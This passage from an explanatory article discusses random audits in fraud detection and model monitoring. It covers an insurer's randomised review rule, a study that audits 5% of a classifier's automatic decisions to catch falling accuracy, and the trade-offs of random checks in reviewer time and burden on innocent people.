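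The example is artificial because claims with the highest possible values are always available, and even the least suspicious claim has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. A real insurer's top-ranked claims would vary more, and the insurer would learn more from them. Revelas and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that their rule always finds the right weights eventually.

The insurer with the overlooked group B shows what the rule might do with rarer fraud. It can review 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims, and its model predicts 200 frauds in group A, 20 in group B and 80 among the others. The randomised rule would divide the reviews in the same proportions:

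| | Reviews in group A | Reviews in group B | Other reviews | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Randomised rule, first month | 333 | 33 | 133 | 78 |
| Randomised rule, once the estimates are right | 172 | 259 | 69 | 113 |
| Highest scores only, once the estimates are right | 0 | 500 | 0 | 150 |

In the first month, the insurer finds 22 fewer frauds. But the 33 reviews in group B uncover about ten, where the model predicted fewer than one, which makes the model's mistake obvious. If the insurer then goes back to reviewing only the highest scores, it finds 50 more frauds a month than before and recovers the loss in about two weeks. If it keeps the randomised rule unchanged, it finds 37 fewer a month than it could. To keep learning, the insurer would miss fewer frauds by reserving a small, fixed share of reviews for random checks than by drawing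 every review at random.

Revelas and colleagues also tested *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for balancing learning and reward. It divides claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group from the evidence so far, and investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. It soon identified the groups with high fraud rates, but its estimates for low-rate groups stayed inaccurate because it rarely investigated their claims. The randomised rule had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the correct formula for how risk varied between claims.

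### Auditing 5% of automatic decisions

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested random checks as a way to detect that a model is getting worse. The model assigns each short request one of five intentions. It decides automatically when it is confident enough and sends the rest to a reviewer. At least 95% of its automatic decisions are supposed to be right. The reviewed requests can't be used to check this, because they are the ones the model was least confident about. Reviewers therefore also audit a random 5% of the automatic decisions.

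The system retrains the model once the audits show, with at least 99% probability, that accuracy has fallen below 95%. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which, partway through, either new topics appeared or the correct answers for some requests were swapped. Without retraining, accuracy on automatic decisions fell by 6.0 points with new topics and 9.5 points with swapped answers.

The alarm was slow, with the first retraining typically coming 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after the answers were swapped. Brom checked accuracy in blocks of 500 requests and found it below 95% in 86% of blocks after the new topics appeared and 93% after the swap. Brom had said in advance that the system would count as useful if it beat the best alternative on cost without breaking the 95% promise much more often. The best alternative in preliminary tests was to retrain the model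 every 3,000 requests. The audited system cost more than this after both harmful changes, but it did better when nothing harmful happened because it avoided unnecessary retraining.

The main problem is that 5% of 500 decisions is only about 25 audits. If accuracy falls from 95% to 89%, the expected number of errors in 25 audits rises from 1.25 to 2.75. A sample this small can't reliably reveal the fall, because nearly half of such samples would contain two errors or fewer after it, and about one in eight would contain three or more before it. The number of audits matters more than the percentage. An organisation that audited 5% of 100,000 automatic decisions a day would have about 5,000 audits and would notice the same fall within a day.

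Another approach left the model unchanged and reset its confidence threshold after every 500 requests. It kept accuracy above 95% more often than the audited system did, though accuracy was still below 95% in 37% of blocks after new topics appeared and in 21% after the answers were swapped. It also needed more labels. For every 1,000 requests, it needed 302 labels in the new-topics test and 572 in the swapped-answers test, compared with 110 and 133 for the audited system.

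Brom also tried giving each audited decision a weight of 20 when the system chose a new threshold after retraining. The weighting reduced the share of blocks with low accuracy by about 18 percentage points when the answers had been swapped, but made no clear difference when topics were new. Brom designed this test after seeing the earlier results, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

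### Fraud let through, time lost and innocent people checked

Reversing a block can let a fraud through, but checking an unflagged case can't, because the organisation would have let that case pass without the check. The objection about fraud therefore applies mainly to lenders and to systems that block automatically. They can limit their losses by setting a cap, as Keswani and colleagues do, or by exploring mostly near the threshold, as Manapat recommends. Neither method reveals much about cases with extreme scores, where a confident mistake would be hardest to notice.

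Reviewers' time is a more serious objection for a bank. Suppose the imaginary bank used five of its 100 daily reviews to check unflagged payments at random, and skipped its five lowest-ranked alerts to make room. If about 30% of such alerts are fraudulent, it would catch 1.5 fewer frauds a day, or nearly 550 a year. The 1,825 random checks a year would find about three frauds that the model had missed. Cardholders' disputes already reveal 130 missed frauds a day, so the bank would do better to study those first. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues have a good case against random checks for a small team like this one.

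The same objection is much weaker for the tax office. One in 20 of its ordinary returns is false, so 100 random audits would find about five that would probably otherwise go undetected. Random checks are most valuable where bad cases are fairly common and outside signals are weak. They also make it harder for cheats to find a type of claim that nobody examines.

Investigators may take random cases less seriously, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues feared. An organisation can reduce this problem by mixing random cases into the normal queue without marking them or showing the model's score. It must still record which cases it picked at random, and with what probability, or it can't weight the results.

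The burden on innocent people is harder to reduce. In the example at the start, the 1,000 random checks would involve 995 people who had done nothing wrong, compared with 700 among the 1,000 flagged cases. That may be acceptable if a check means a text message about a card payment, but not if investigators search a welfare recipient's home. Random selection at least spreads the burden evenly, while a model may impose it on the same groups year after year. An agency can also reduce the burden by promising, as Amsterdam did when it tested its welfare model, that the re-examination will have no consequences for the applicant, or by starting with records it already holds, although a lighter check misses more wrongdoing.
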